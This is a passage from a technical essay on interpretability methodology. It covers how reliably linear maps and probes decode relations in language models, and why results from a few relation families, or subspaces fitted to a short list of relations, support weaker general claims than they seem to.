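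On the subjectivity task, Gemma gives nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, which leaves a probe almost nothing to predict. Llama's answers vary more, but they are no more accurate than always picking the more common label. The probe is therefore predicting Llama's answers, many of them wrong, so a score of 0.88 doesn't show that the model represents subjectivity.

Valer and colleagues also adapted the older affine method to their sentences, but it performed nearly as well as their probe only for truthfulness. The two methods need different prompts, which distorted some of the comparisons, but the gap supports the suspicion that a poor affine map can miss linear structure. This can't settle the case of the CEOs, because almost every company has a different CEO, so a probe has no small set of answers to learn. For languages, it can learn to choose among 20 from thousands of labelled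 sentences.

### Relations grouped by shared property

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested which relations resemble each other by applying the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. A map that captured only "the country this city is in" should fail on dishes or first names. They tested the original 47 relations, then an extended set of 79 that they designed to overlap more. They mainly used GPT-J and found the same overall pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

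Most maps worked best on their own relation, but some also worked well on other relations in the same group. One group contained relations whose answer is a country, and another contained relations between opposites. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a personal characteristic and a university degree were interchangeable, each scoring around 0.65 on all three relations. The occupation map even scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic map did. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps are not specific to a relation but extract a coarse property of the subject, such as its country.

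The gender block is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because there are only two possible answers and always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5. Country names are better evidence because there are many of them. Another block contained relations such as the company that makes a chip and the mathematician a theorem is named after. These relations have unrelated meanings, but the subject's name often contains the answer, so one copying operation works for all of them. Similarly, the map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

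Intuition predicted the blocks poorly. Christ and colleagues expected all the gender relations to fall in one block, but those about roles separated from those about the names of actors, athletes and the like. The relations they had grouped under "age" did not help each other at all. Counting relation families by kind of subject would separate cities from first names, even though the country of a city and the birthplace a name suggests both depend on the country property. It would also put capitals and currencies together despite their very different scores.

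Because country-valued relations share these properties, a result for one is decent evidence about another. Testing a second one therefore adds little, and ten of them provide far fewer than ten independent observations.

Christ and colleagues also trained a small model to generate a relation's map from a description of the relation, then tested it on 20 relations from the extended set that had been held out of training. It beat always guessing the most common answer on 15 of them. However, it succeeded only where the training set contained a relation so similar that the two relations' maps were interchangeable.

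The same approach did far better on arithmetic. The relations were 50 operations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", and the maps generated for held-out operations gave the correct answer 96% of the time on average. This is impressive evidence that a model of this kind can generalise to new relations. But "plus 6" has close neighbours on either side, whereas factual relations such as a country's currency and a company's CEO have no comparable relations between them.

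A synthetic task can remove all differences between relations. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that memorises invented facts about *N* subjects. Each of the *R* relations randomly pairs the subjects one-to-one with answers from the same set. They proved that a vector of *6R log N + 1* numbers per subject is enough. In their construction, the vector has one block for each relation, containing the answer, and a small network selects the block for the relation being asked about. Networks they trained in the usual way learned a similar scheme. When the researchers froze the selecting network and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, it also handled new sets of facts.

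In that design no relation is harder than another except by chance, so success on a new relation is expected. Real relations differ in how many answers they have and how common those answers are. The random pairings leave out both differences, so the result is not evidence that real relations are interchangeable. For real models, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest only that a similar structure might emerge at intermediate layers, particularly for entities whose names take several tokens.

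### Predicting the score without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues investigated why some relations are easier to decode than others. They used the 28 relations in the original dataset whose subjects are named entities, and a single neutral prompt, "[name] is known for". With this prompt, they computed an average Jacobian over other entities of the same type. They then subtracted those entities' activations from the subject's activation and applied the Jacobian to the difference. This method, which they call an entity lens, ranks the whole vocabulary by how readily the model produces each token about the subject.

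They then looked up where the model's answer to the relation's actual question came in that ranking. The median position was about third for the country a city is in, about seventh for capitals, and below thirty-thousandth for CEOs. These positions predicted faithfulness well, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 28 relations. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out, so the many relations about people do not account for it.

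Rohweder and colleagues infer that decodability depends largely on what the subject's representation already carries, not on the relation. On this view, the representation of France carries Paris whatever the question, so a simple map can find it. This fits the evidence, but "without the relation" is a little misleading. The lens never receives the relation, but its score depends on the position of that relation's answer. The same representation of France must give a good position for the capital and a bad one for the currency. The lens measures how prominent an answer is for a subject, which still has to be checked for each relation.

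Prominence also fails to predict the extremes. Maps for a name's gender and a landmark's continent were more faithful than the lens predicted, probably because these relations have only a few possible answers. Maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs were less faithful than predicted. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, after a small change to the neutral prompt for some of them. In one of these, Qwen3 8B, different neutral prompts gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73, so the results of a study of why relations differ can depend on the prompt template.

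Rohweder and colleagues ran a more direct test by swapping parts between the maps for two relations, capitals and largest cities. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The full map for capitals gave 12 correct capitals. They then kept its constant vector *bᵣ* but took the subject-dependent part, *βWᵣs*, from the map for largest cities. This combination still gave 12 correct capitals, while the constant vector alone gave none. The reverse swap gave 8 correct largest cities instead of 12. Most of what is specific to the relation seems to be in the constant vector, and the subject-dependent part seems partly reusable. This agrees with the idea of shared properties, but only two pairs of relations in the dataset were suitable for the test.

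### Answer counts, tokens and frequency

The next table gives the extremes for the studies that measured agreement with the model's own answers. The rows aren't directly comparable, since the methods and test items differ. Christ and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the true answer, which is a different measure.

| Study | Model | Relations | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
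| Hernandez and colleagues | GPT-J | 47 | adjective comparative and occupation gender, 0.98 | company CEO, 0.06 |
| Xia and Kalita | GPT-J | 38 | 14 morphological relations, average 0.95 | all others, average 0.61 |
| Valer and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | 4 | language, tense and truthfulness, all above 0.90 | subjectivity, 0.88 |
| Valer and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B | 4 | tense and truthfulness, about 0.90 or higher | subjectivity, 0.50 |
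| Rohweder and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B | 28 | country language, 1.00 | company CEO, 0.05 |

Some of these differences have little to do with how the model represents the relation. The number of different answers matters a lot, for example. Comparatives and occupation gender tie for first place for GPT-J at 0.98, but the score is much less informative for occupation gender, which has two answers and about ten test items, than for comparatives, which have 57 answers and about 60 items. The perfect score for country language comes from fewer than ten countries.

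Tokenisation can inflate a relation's score. Rohweder and colleagues at first found perfect faithfulness for the years in which US presidents were born and elected. The tokenizer had split each year into a space followed by digits, and both the map and the model were correctly predicting the space. Correcting this lowered the scores to 0.74 and 0.79. Without the correction, their main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. Hernandez and colleagues left out the same two relations for LLaMA-13B because its tokenizer splits years into single digits, so nearly all the answers begin with "1".

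Universities have a similar problem. For 54 of 91 people, OLMo-3-7B's first token is "University", so a map can agree with the model without identifying any particular university. The score of 0.59 for this relation is probably too high. But shared first tokens can't explain the low scores for parents. The dataset's 962 different mothers have only 380 different first tokens in GPT-J, which should inflate the score for that relation, yet it is still only 0.14.

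The model sometimes links a name to a different subject than the dataset does, which may partly explain a low score for actors or stars. The dataset lists Barry Sobel as an actor, but the lens returned "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which suit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it returned words about computer-controlled machining.

Frequency is harder to separate from representation. Rohweder and colleagues estimated how likely the model is to produce each answer token after generic openings, and this barely correlated with faithfulness (−0.11). Faithfulness correlated more strongly with how often the answers appear in OLMo's training documents (0.57) and how often subject and answer appear in the same document (0.46). They treat these figures as exploratory. The last correlation is in line with earlier work they cite by Merullo and colleagues, which found that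 maps were more faithful for subjects and objects that often occur together in the training data.

This kind of frequency effect need not be an artefact, because a model may store common facts in a form that a simple map can decode and rare ones in some other form. The finding would then hold for the facts tested but not for others, even within the same relation. The 22 countries are a small example. Nine were in the original dataset, and the map gave the correct capital for seven of them. Rohweder and colleagues added the other 13, which are rarer in text. The map gave the correct capital for only five of these, although the model itself gave all 13 correctly. For Ivory Coast and Morocco, the map produced "Paris".

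## The number of relation families as a sample size

The concept swaps in the Claude study succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. For that figure to describe relations in general, it must also hold for relations that nobody tested. All the trials come from four families, grouped by kind of entity, and results within a family tend to be similar. If swaps work well for countries, a hundred more country swaps will mostly confirm that, but they won't show how well swaps work for diseases or musical instruments.

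For a claim about relations in general, thousands of prompts from four families therefore provide little more evidence than four observations. The exact amount depends on how much the families differ from each other compared with how much the relations and items differ within each family.

### The variance of an average over families

Imagine a large population of relation families, each with its own true success rate. A researcher draws *F* families at random, then *R* relations from each family and *n* items for each relation, and averages the results. Another researcher who did the same would get a different average, for three reasons. Families differ from each other, with standard deviation *s_F*. Relations differ from the average of their family, with standard deviation *s_R*. Single items succeed or fail around the rate of their relation, with standard deviation *s_e*. The variance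 of the overall average is

*s_F²/F + s_R²/(FR) + s_e²/(FRn)*

Each kind of variation shrinks as the number of independent draws of that kind grows. Adding items per relation reduces only the last term, adding relations within the same families reduces the last two, and only adding families reduces the first.

For example, let *s_F* = 0.25, *s_R* = 0.10 and *s_e* = 0.45, which are assumed values, not experimental estimates. A family's success rate is then typically about 25 percentage points from the overall average, and a relation's is about 10 points from its family's. With four families, four relations in each and twelve items per relation, the three variance terms are 0.0156, 0.0006 and 0.0011. Families contribute 90% of the variance, and the standard error, which is the square root of the total, is about 0.132.

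The next table compares this design with some others. Its last column uses the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), with *p* = 76/192. This formula treats all *N* trials as independent.

| Families | Relations per family | Items per relation | Trials | Standard error | Plain binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 192 | 0.132 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,200 | 19,200 | 0.128 | 0.004 |
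| 4 | 40 | 12 | 1,920 | 0.126 | 0.011 |
| 16 | 1 | 12 | 192 | 0.075 | 0.035 |
| 36 | 1 | 12 | 432 | 0.050 | 0.024 |

A hundred times as many items barely change the standard error, although the binomial formula suggests a tenfold improvement. Spreading the original 192 trials over sixteen families, with one relation each, nearly halves it at no extra cost in trials. (The cost in researchers' time is another matter, since each new family needs its own entities, templates and checks that the model knows the facts.)

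The binomial formula gives a 95% interval that extends about 7 points either side of 40%. With a standard error of 0.132, the interval extends 26 points either side, but this assumes we know how much families vary. A researcher would have to estimate that variation from the four families in the test, which are too few for a reliable estimate. The standard correction, a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, widens the interval to 42 points either side, so it runs from zero to just over 80%.

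The value of *s_e* is slightly too high for trials that can only succeed or fail. At a success rate of 40%, the three variances have to add up to about 0.24, which would make *s_e* about 0.41. The standard error would still be 0.131, because items contribute so little to it. The formula makes a more serious simplification by treating the twelve items for each relation as independent draws. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they are the twelve ordered pairs of four entities. Each entity takes part in six of the twelve swaps, so one entity that the model represents unusually could affect all six.

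The binomial formula does answer a question, but a narrower one. Statisticians call a factor fixed if a claim concerns only the cases tested, and random if those cases stand for a larger population. A fixed factor adds no sampling error, so its term drops out of the variance. With the assumed values, the same 192 trials therefore have three different standard errors:

| What the claim covers | Standard error |
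|---|---|
| New items from the same sixteen relations | 0.032 |
| New relations from the same four families | 0.041 |
| New families | 0.132 |

The 3.5-point error is broadly valid for the 40% result on these sixteen relations, but it is a mistake to apply it to relations in general. Published error bars make this mistake easy. For instance, the Claude study gives Wilson intervals, a refined version of the binomial formula, for an experiment with 90 two-hop prompts. The intervals are a reasonable guide to how another 90 prompts of the same kind would turn out, but not to results on prompts of another kind.

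### Effective number of relations

Sixteen relations seem like a better sample than four families. To measure how much better, we can calculate how many unrelated relations would give an equally precise average.

Suppose there are *K* relations, *m* from each family, and enough items to measure each relation's success rate exactly. Let *v* be the variance of these rates across the population, and *r* the correlation between two relations in the same family. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *K*². There are *K* variances, each equal to *v*. Each relation also has *m* − 1 others in its family, which adds *K*(*m* − 1) covariances of *rv*. Relations from different families are independent, so they add nothing. The result is

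*v*(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*K*

With unrelated relations, the variance would be *v* divided by their number. The effective number of relations is therefore

*K*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The effective sample size equals *K*, the number of relations, if results within a family are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), and the number of families if they are always identical (*r* = 1). The standard deviations assumed above imply *r* = *s_F*²/(*s_F*² + *s_R*²) = 0.86, so sixteen relations in four families count as about 4.5 independent relations.

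Adding relations from new families raises the effective number more than adding relations to existing families. A fifth relation in each of the four families would raise it only from 4.46 to 4.50. One relation from each of four new families would raise it to about 8.4, if every family had equal weight in the average.

All this depends on *r*, which nobody has measured for the swap experiment on a large sample of families. The next table keeps the total variation between relations about the same but divides it differently.

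| *s_F* | *s_R* | *r* | Effective number of 16 relations | Standard error, 192 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 4.5 | 0.132 |
| 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 6.4 | 0.111 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 11.3 | 0.086 |

The lower rows may be more accurate for some findings. Linear maps did well on some relations about people and badly on others, so for that finding the kind of entity is a loose grouping, and a second relation about people is a fairly informative test. Relations that depend on the same property, such as the country, would have a higher *r*. The calculation should use families within which results are correlated, but a researcher may not know these families until the results are in. Counting families by kind of entity is a cautious first guess that can err in either direction, since two families may also share a property and therefore count as fewer than two independent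 draws. But even in the bottom row, the standard error is more than twice what the binomial formula gives.

### When every family succeeds

Researchers often report that an effect appeared in every relation family they tried. The observed spread between families is then small or zero. A standard error calculated from that spread makes the result look very precise, so a different calculation is more useful.

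Decide in advance what counts as success for a family, say a swap that works in at least 60% of trials. Let *q* be the share of families in the population that would fail. If a researcher draws *F* families at random, the probability that all of them succeed is (1 − *q*)^*F*. Failure rates that would make this outcome rarer than 5% can be ruled out at the usual level of confidence. The highest rate that remains is the solution of (1 − *q*)^*F* = 0.05, which is

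*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*F*)

| Families tested, all successful | Failure rate that could still be true |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 47 | 6% |

After three successes out of three, nearly two thirds of all families could still fail, though this doesn't mean that such a high rate is likely. At that rate, three random families would all succeed in one study out of twenty, and the bound allows for this being such a study. A Bayesian who starts by considering every failure rate equally likely would get a somewhat lower bound of 53%. Someone with good reason to expect all families to behave alike could start with a more optimistic prior, but would have to defend that reason, since three families provide little support for it.

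The formula does not include the number of items. Testing thousands of prompts per family makes it more certain that each of the three families succeeds, but not that untested families would.

Hernandez and colleagues list 46 relations for GPT-J, and linear maps scored at least 0.50 on 31 of them. Someone who picked three of the 46 at random would have had a 30% chance of seeing all three reach that score, and might have concluded that linear maps work for relations in general, although they scored lower on the other 15. The maps for a country's capital, largest city and language all reached 0.50, so someone who chose those three might have concluded the same.

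### Random and hand-picked families

Researchers almost never draw families at random from a defined population, although everything so far assumes that they do. They choose relations that are convenient to test, and the effect may be unusually strong in these.

Testing only convenient families is worse than having a small sample, because adding more of them doesn't correct the bias. Suppose 30% of all families are convenient to test, and an effect appears in 90% of these but only 20% of the others. The true rate over all families is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%. A researcher who tests only convenient families will find about 90%, whether the sample contains four families or four hundred. As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks, but the estimate remains wrong. The variance formula measures how much results would vary if the researcher repeated the same selection method, so it doesn't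 measure any bias in that method.

Selecting families by hand need not make the result look better, since researchers may add a family because they suspect the result will not hold for it. With so few families, deliberately choosing ones that differ as much as possible may be wiser than drawing them at random, which could easily produce three kinds of place. Number words were an informative choice in the Claude study for this reason. But conclusions drawn from deliberately varied families depend on the researchers' judgment about which differences matter, and no formula turns that judgment into a margin of error.

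There is no agreed list of all relations, so it isn't obvious what the population would be. One could take the relations in a public knowledge base, or those that come up in a sample of users' questions, and the two lists could give quite different averages for the same model. The evolution of Pokémon might have the same weight as the capital of a country in the knowledge base, while in the sample of questions the relations people ask about most would have the most weight. The variance formula above weights every family equally, so it needs changing if a claim is about questions as people ask them.

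Excluding relations also changes the population. If researchers drop relations whose answers take more than one token, the population becomes relations with single-token answers. A random sample from that smaller population would still support a useful claim, provided the researchers state the restriction.

### Clark, Yarkoni and clustered errors

Psychologists ran into this problem long before anyone studied language models. Suppose an experiment tests whether people read nouns faster than verbs, with fifty participants and twenty words of each type. Researchers used to analyse the participants as a sample of people in general, but the words as if they were the only nouns and verbs. If the twenty nouns happened to be easy ones, the difference would be highly significant but would disappear with another set of words. Recruiting more participants wouldn't help, just as adding items doesn't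 help when there are only four relation families. Clark (1973) argued in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* that researchers who want to generalise over language have to treat the words as a sample too. He proposed a statistic called min *F*′, which combines a test across participants with a test across words.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure how often different tests report an effect that doesn't exist. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among participants, or only among words, did so at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time for a test with an intended error rate of 5%. But min *F*′, which allows for both, was very conservative when words differed little from each other or when participants responded to the treatment in much the same way, so it could miss real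 effects. Likewise, if relation families are nearly interchangeable, treating them as a random sample will make a general claim look less certain than it is. But showing that they are interchangeable would require testing a good number of them.

Raaijmakers and colleagues objected in 1999 that the correction is often unnecessary. Careful researchers match the words in the two conditions for difficulty, which removes much of the bias. Interpretability researchers could make a similar defence, because a counterfactual pair is an extreme form of matching. Matching prevents a difference in difficulty between two prompts from looking like an effect of the intervention, but the size of the effect can still differ between countries and number words. This matters because a claim about relations in general is a claim about the typical size of that effect.

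The problem persisted after Clark's paper. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found it throughout brain-imaging research, where an experiment records responses to a sample of faces or words. They write that the analyses universally fail to model variation between stimuli in a way that would let the results generalise to other stimuli, so the conclusions technically apply only to the stimuli in each study.

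*The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) extended the argument to everything researchers intend to generalise over, including tasks and research sites. Leaving these out of the statistical model can greatly increase the number of false positives. Yarkoni also thinks it leads researchers to make broad verbal claims with no meaningful connection to the quantities they estimated. An example is the claim that a model represents countries in a form that any relation can use, when the estimated quantity is an average over sixteen hand-picked relations.

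*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a reply to Yarkoni, argues that generalisation comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, not from observing an effect in many settings. This argument has some merit, since nobody tests a law of physics on a random sample of objects. If researchers understood how later layers use the representation of a country, they might be able to say which untested relations should behave the same way, and why.

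The Claude study contains the start of such an explanation. Swaps tended to fail when the activation contained little of the original concept's vector before the intervention. Activations for countries contained the most and those for number words the least. If this pattern holds generally, researchers could predict how well swaps will work in a new family from its activations alone. But the comparison again covers only four families, and countries and number words differ in many other ways. A theory can reduce the number of families needed to support a general claim, but only after it has correctly predicted results for families that were not used to develop it.

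In model evaluation, the same concern takes the form of clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. He starts from the supposition that the questions are a random draw from an unseen larger population, and then relaxes it so that whole groups are drawn together. If *s_i* is the score on question *i*, *s̄* is the average and *N* is the number of questions, then

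*SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/N²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)*

where *SE* is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. When questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If their scores match perfectly, each group counts as one observation. If they are unrelated, the ordinary error is correct.

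Miller computed both standard errors for real models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, 1.88 times on MGSM and 3.05 times on DROP. RACE-H and DROP both test reading comprehension, so the effect of grouping can differ a lot even between benchmarks of the same general type. MGSM is the closest parallel to rewording a question about capitals, because it has the same 250 mathematics problems in each of ten languages, or 2,500 questions in all. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, a ratio of 1.88 means these give about as much precision as 2,500/1.88², or roughly 700, independent questions, which is more than the 250 original problems but far fewer than 2,500.

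When this method is applied to a claim about relations, each family is a group. Suppose four families of 48 trials each had 36, 20, 14 and 6 successes. (These counts are invented, but they again add up to 76 out of 192.) The clustered standard error is then 0.115, more than three times the binomial figure. Even this is too low, because the formula uses deviations from an average computed from the same four families. Correcting for this hardly matters with hundreds of groups, but with four it raises the error to 0.132.

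Adding items without adding relation families can reduce the variance only so far. Miller's paper also describes a similar limit for repeated answers to the same question. Asking each question several times reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but not the variation between questions. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, repeated asking can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

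Comparing two methods can require fewer families than measuring how often each one works. If both methods are tested on the same families, one can analyse the difference between them in each family, so a family that is hard for both has little influence on the result. Miller gives the standard error of such a difference as √(*SE_A*² + *SE_B*² − 2*ρ SE_A SE_B*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If both methods have a standard error of 0.132 and their results correlate at 0.9 across families, the standard error of the difference is 0.059. It would be 0.187 if each method were tested on a separate sample of families. Four families might therefore be enough to show that one kind of intervention works clearly better than another, even though they give only a very rough estimate of how often either works.

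Lack of software is no longer an obstacle to using clustered errors. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing evaluations, implements them along with methods for paired comparisons, and its documentation emphasises that all of these methods are decades old. However, the documentation describes grouping repeated answers to the same question, so researchers making a claim about relations still have to decide what the families are.

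### Existence claims and general claims

A researcher might object that most of this is irrelevant to the many papers that only set out to show that a model can do something. One relation family is enough to show that. If the spider swap is sound, the model uses an unstated intermediate step at least sometimes, whatever the results for other families. One family is also enough to refute a general claim. The claim that a model handles every relation with a linear map is false if linear maps fail for company CEOs, even if they work for every other relation.

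This reply is correct, and it justifies a good deal of research on narrow tasks. But it holds only under certain conditions.

The result within the one family has to be sound. For an existence claim, researchers have to rule out other explanations of a success, such as a representation of "Italian-speaking" being mistaken for one of Italy. A refutation requires showing that the model lacks what they were looking for, and the poor score for CEOs isn't enough by itself to show that.

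The researchers must also account for how they found the family. Suppose they test 47 relations for an effect that none of them has, each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one relation passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁷, or 91%, so the best result alone would not prove that the effect exists. Testing that relation again on new items would solve the problem and take little work.

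Finally, the claim has to remain an existence claim. "Language models compute the intermediate step" is true in one sense if a model does so once, but most readers will take it to describe what models usually do. Anyone relying on the finding needs it to be true in that more general sense. For example, a developer who plans to monitor a model with a probe has to know how often the probe works on unchecked material, and a single success is almost no help with that.

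The claim that an effect appears in most families is stronger than "at least one" and weaker than "all", and one counterexample doesn't refute it. If the claim is true, the probability that the effect is absent from all *F* families drawn at random is less than 0.5^*F*, which drops below 5% at *F* = 5. Rejecting the claim at the 5% level therefore takes at least five randomly drawn families, even if the effect is absent from every one.

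## Probes and subspaces fitted on a short list of relations

With few relation families, a success rate has a wide margin of error. A short list of relations can also create the geometric pattern that researchers then report. Claims about geometry describe how the activations for different relations lie relative to each other. For example, the activations may share a low-dimensional subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), or two of them may point in opposite directions. With two or three relations, some of these descriptions are true of any vectors, even random ones.

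### Three points always lie in a plane

Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations over many prompts for each of *K* relations, then subtracts the overall mean from each average to focus on how the relations differ. The centred vectors sum to zero, so each one equals minus the sum of the others. They therefore span at most *K* − 1 dimensions, however many numbers each activation contains.

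Here is an invented example in which *K* = 3 and each activation has three numbers. The last two columns show the results of two linear maps used in the next subsection.

| Relation | Average activation | After centring | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −2/3, −1/3) | 1 | 2 |
| Currency | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1/3, −1/3) | 3 | 1 |
| Mother | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 2 | 3 |

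The first coordinate of every centred vector is zero, so the vectors lie in a plane. Other averages might have given a tilted plane, but any three points lie in some plane. The same is true of three lists of random numbers, however long the lists are, so finding that three relations occupy only two of the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations is not a discovery about the model.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, states that centring leaves at most *V* − 1 directions for a concept with *V* possible values. One of its analyses had only 0.7 to 2.4 problems for each dimension of the activations. Sampling noise inflates the measured separation between values in that analysis, so the study does not interpret its size.

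Centring also affects angles. Two centred averages always point in opposite directions, so a study of only "above" and "below" would find this whatever the model did. If three centred averages have equal length, the cosines of the angles between them average −1/2, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. After centring, three random vectors with thousands of dimensions are also close to 120 degrees apart.

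*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from probes on a few spatial relations that Llama-3.2-3B organises spatial meaning in an accessible, low-dimensional subspace. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, which is good evidence that the relations are decodable. But the subspace is low-dimensional partly because so few relations were tested. Finding 47 relations close to a plane would be more informative, since they could have spread over 46 dimensions.

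Researchers can learn something from a subspace fitted on a short list by testing it on new material. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", and measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changes when the question is about Bob instead of Alice. The hypothesis was that this change depends on the order of the facts in the list, not on the names. Four facts have four positions in the list, so the average changes between positions span at most three dimensions.

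Zhou tested whether lists with new names and foods produce changes in the same three dimensions, which the bound does not imply. The subspace fitted on other lists contained 69% of the squared length of the new changes in Qwen2.5-7B, 52% in Llama-3.1-8B and 33% in Gemma-3-4B. A random three-dimensional subspace would contain about 0.1%. Adding the average change from the first fact to the second also made the model answer with the second fact of a new list. Across all pairs of positions, this kind of intervention produced the intended answer in 84% of cases in Qwen, 36% in Llama and 54% in Gemma, while random vectors of the same length did so in at most 0.01%. The evidence for a shared structure comes from these tests on new lists and does not depend on the subspace being small.

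### Some linear map fits any arrangement

Researchers often train a linear map that moves the averages into a proposed arrangement, rather than describing them as they are. They might propose that the model places relations on a scale, and look for a direction along which the averages fall in the proposed order. In the example above, map A multiplies the three numbers of each average by 1, 2 and −1 and adds the results, which gives the order capital, mother, currency. Map B uses 2, −1 and 2, and gives currency, capital, mother. Both maps fit perfectly, although they support incompatible theories.

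This works whenever the averages are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Let the columns of *M* be the *K* averages, and let the columns of *T* be any *K* positions. Because the averages are independent, the pseudoinverse *M*⁺ satisfies *M*⁺*M* = *I*. The map *B* = *TM*⁺ therefore gives *BM* = *T*, which puts every average exactly at its chosen position. A handful of averages with thousands of numbers each will almost always be independent.

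Centred averages are always linearly dependent, because they add up to zero, but this barely limits what a linear map can do with them. As long as they span all *K* − 1 dimensions, a linear map can send them to any arrangement centred on zero, and the distances and directions between points don't depend on where the centre is. For *K* = 3, a linear map can turn the triangle of averages into any other triangle.

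The argument is about averages, and individual prompts scatter around them. If a map sends hundreds of prompts for each relation close to the right position, the model must treat prompts for the same relation alike and differently from prompts for other relations. That finding would hold equally for map A and map B. To decide between the two theories, we need a relation that neither map was fitted on. Suppose the average for languages is (1, 0, 1). Map A then puts languages at 0, below the other three relations, and map B puts them at 4, above them. This would test any theory that predicted in advance where languages belong.

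*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector with which a model writes a feature into its activations from the vector that a probe needs to read it. It proves that the two can be almost perpendicular, and that different features can have probe vectors pointing in almost the same direction. This can't happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, but researchers can't assume that they do. The angle between two probes is therefore weak evidence about the angle between the features.

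### Control tasks and untrained models

A similar worry arose earlier about probes in general, since a flexible enough probe can learn to predict labels that the model does not represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the language model ELMo, and then trained the same kind of probe on a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these tags, so the probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

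Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes scored about the same on the real task, but the second could have achieved almost as much by memorising words. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the second probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy on the real task stayed at 97.2%.

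Many researchers instead use a baseline that fits the same probe to a network with random weights. This shows whether training made the information easier to read, but not how much the probe can memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe scored almost the same on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on an untrained version (96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. They conclude that the probe relied on word identity in the untrained network and on something the model had learned in the trained one.

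A large gap between a trained and an untrained network can also mislead, because training may only have moved the activations for three relations apart, after which a linear map can arrange them in any way. To detect this, a researcher would need a control task that assigns the relations random positions in the proposed arrangement. In the example with three averages, the random positions would fit as well as the proposed ones, so selectivity would be zero.

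In general, the random labels have to follow any pattern the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would repair a wrong answer. Activations from early in the reasoning repaired answers more often, so a probe could have succeeded from position alone. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes still did better than their controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels of whole sequences for the same purpose. Its control probes stayed at the baseline, while nearly all the real probes were close to perfect.

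Selectivity has its critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, although other experiments in the study had suggested that the method was particularly selective. The study attributes this to a flawed assumption behind control tasks, that a representation can't contain information about random labels. Each label depends only on the word, so a representation that identifies the word also contains information about its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the representation. But selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes a high value to mean that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Even if that is right, it applies only to the properties tested.

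### Distance and direction in the Polar Probe

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave models short descriptions of how several things are related, such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." They propose, ambitiously, that the model represents these things in a subspace where the distance between two of them shows whether they are related, and the direction shows how. Their test of this claim is much stronger than fitting three averages.

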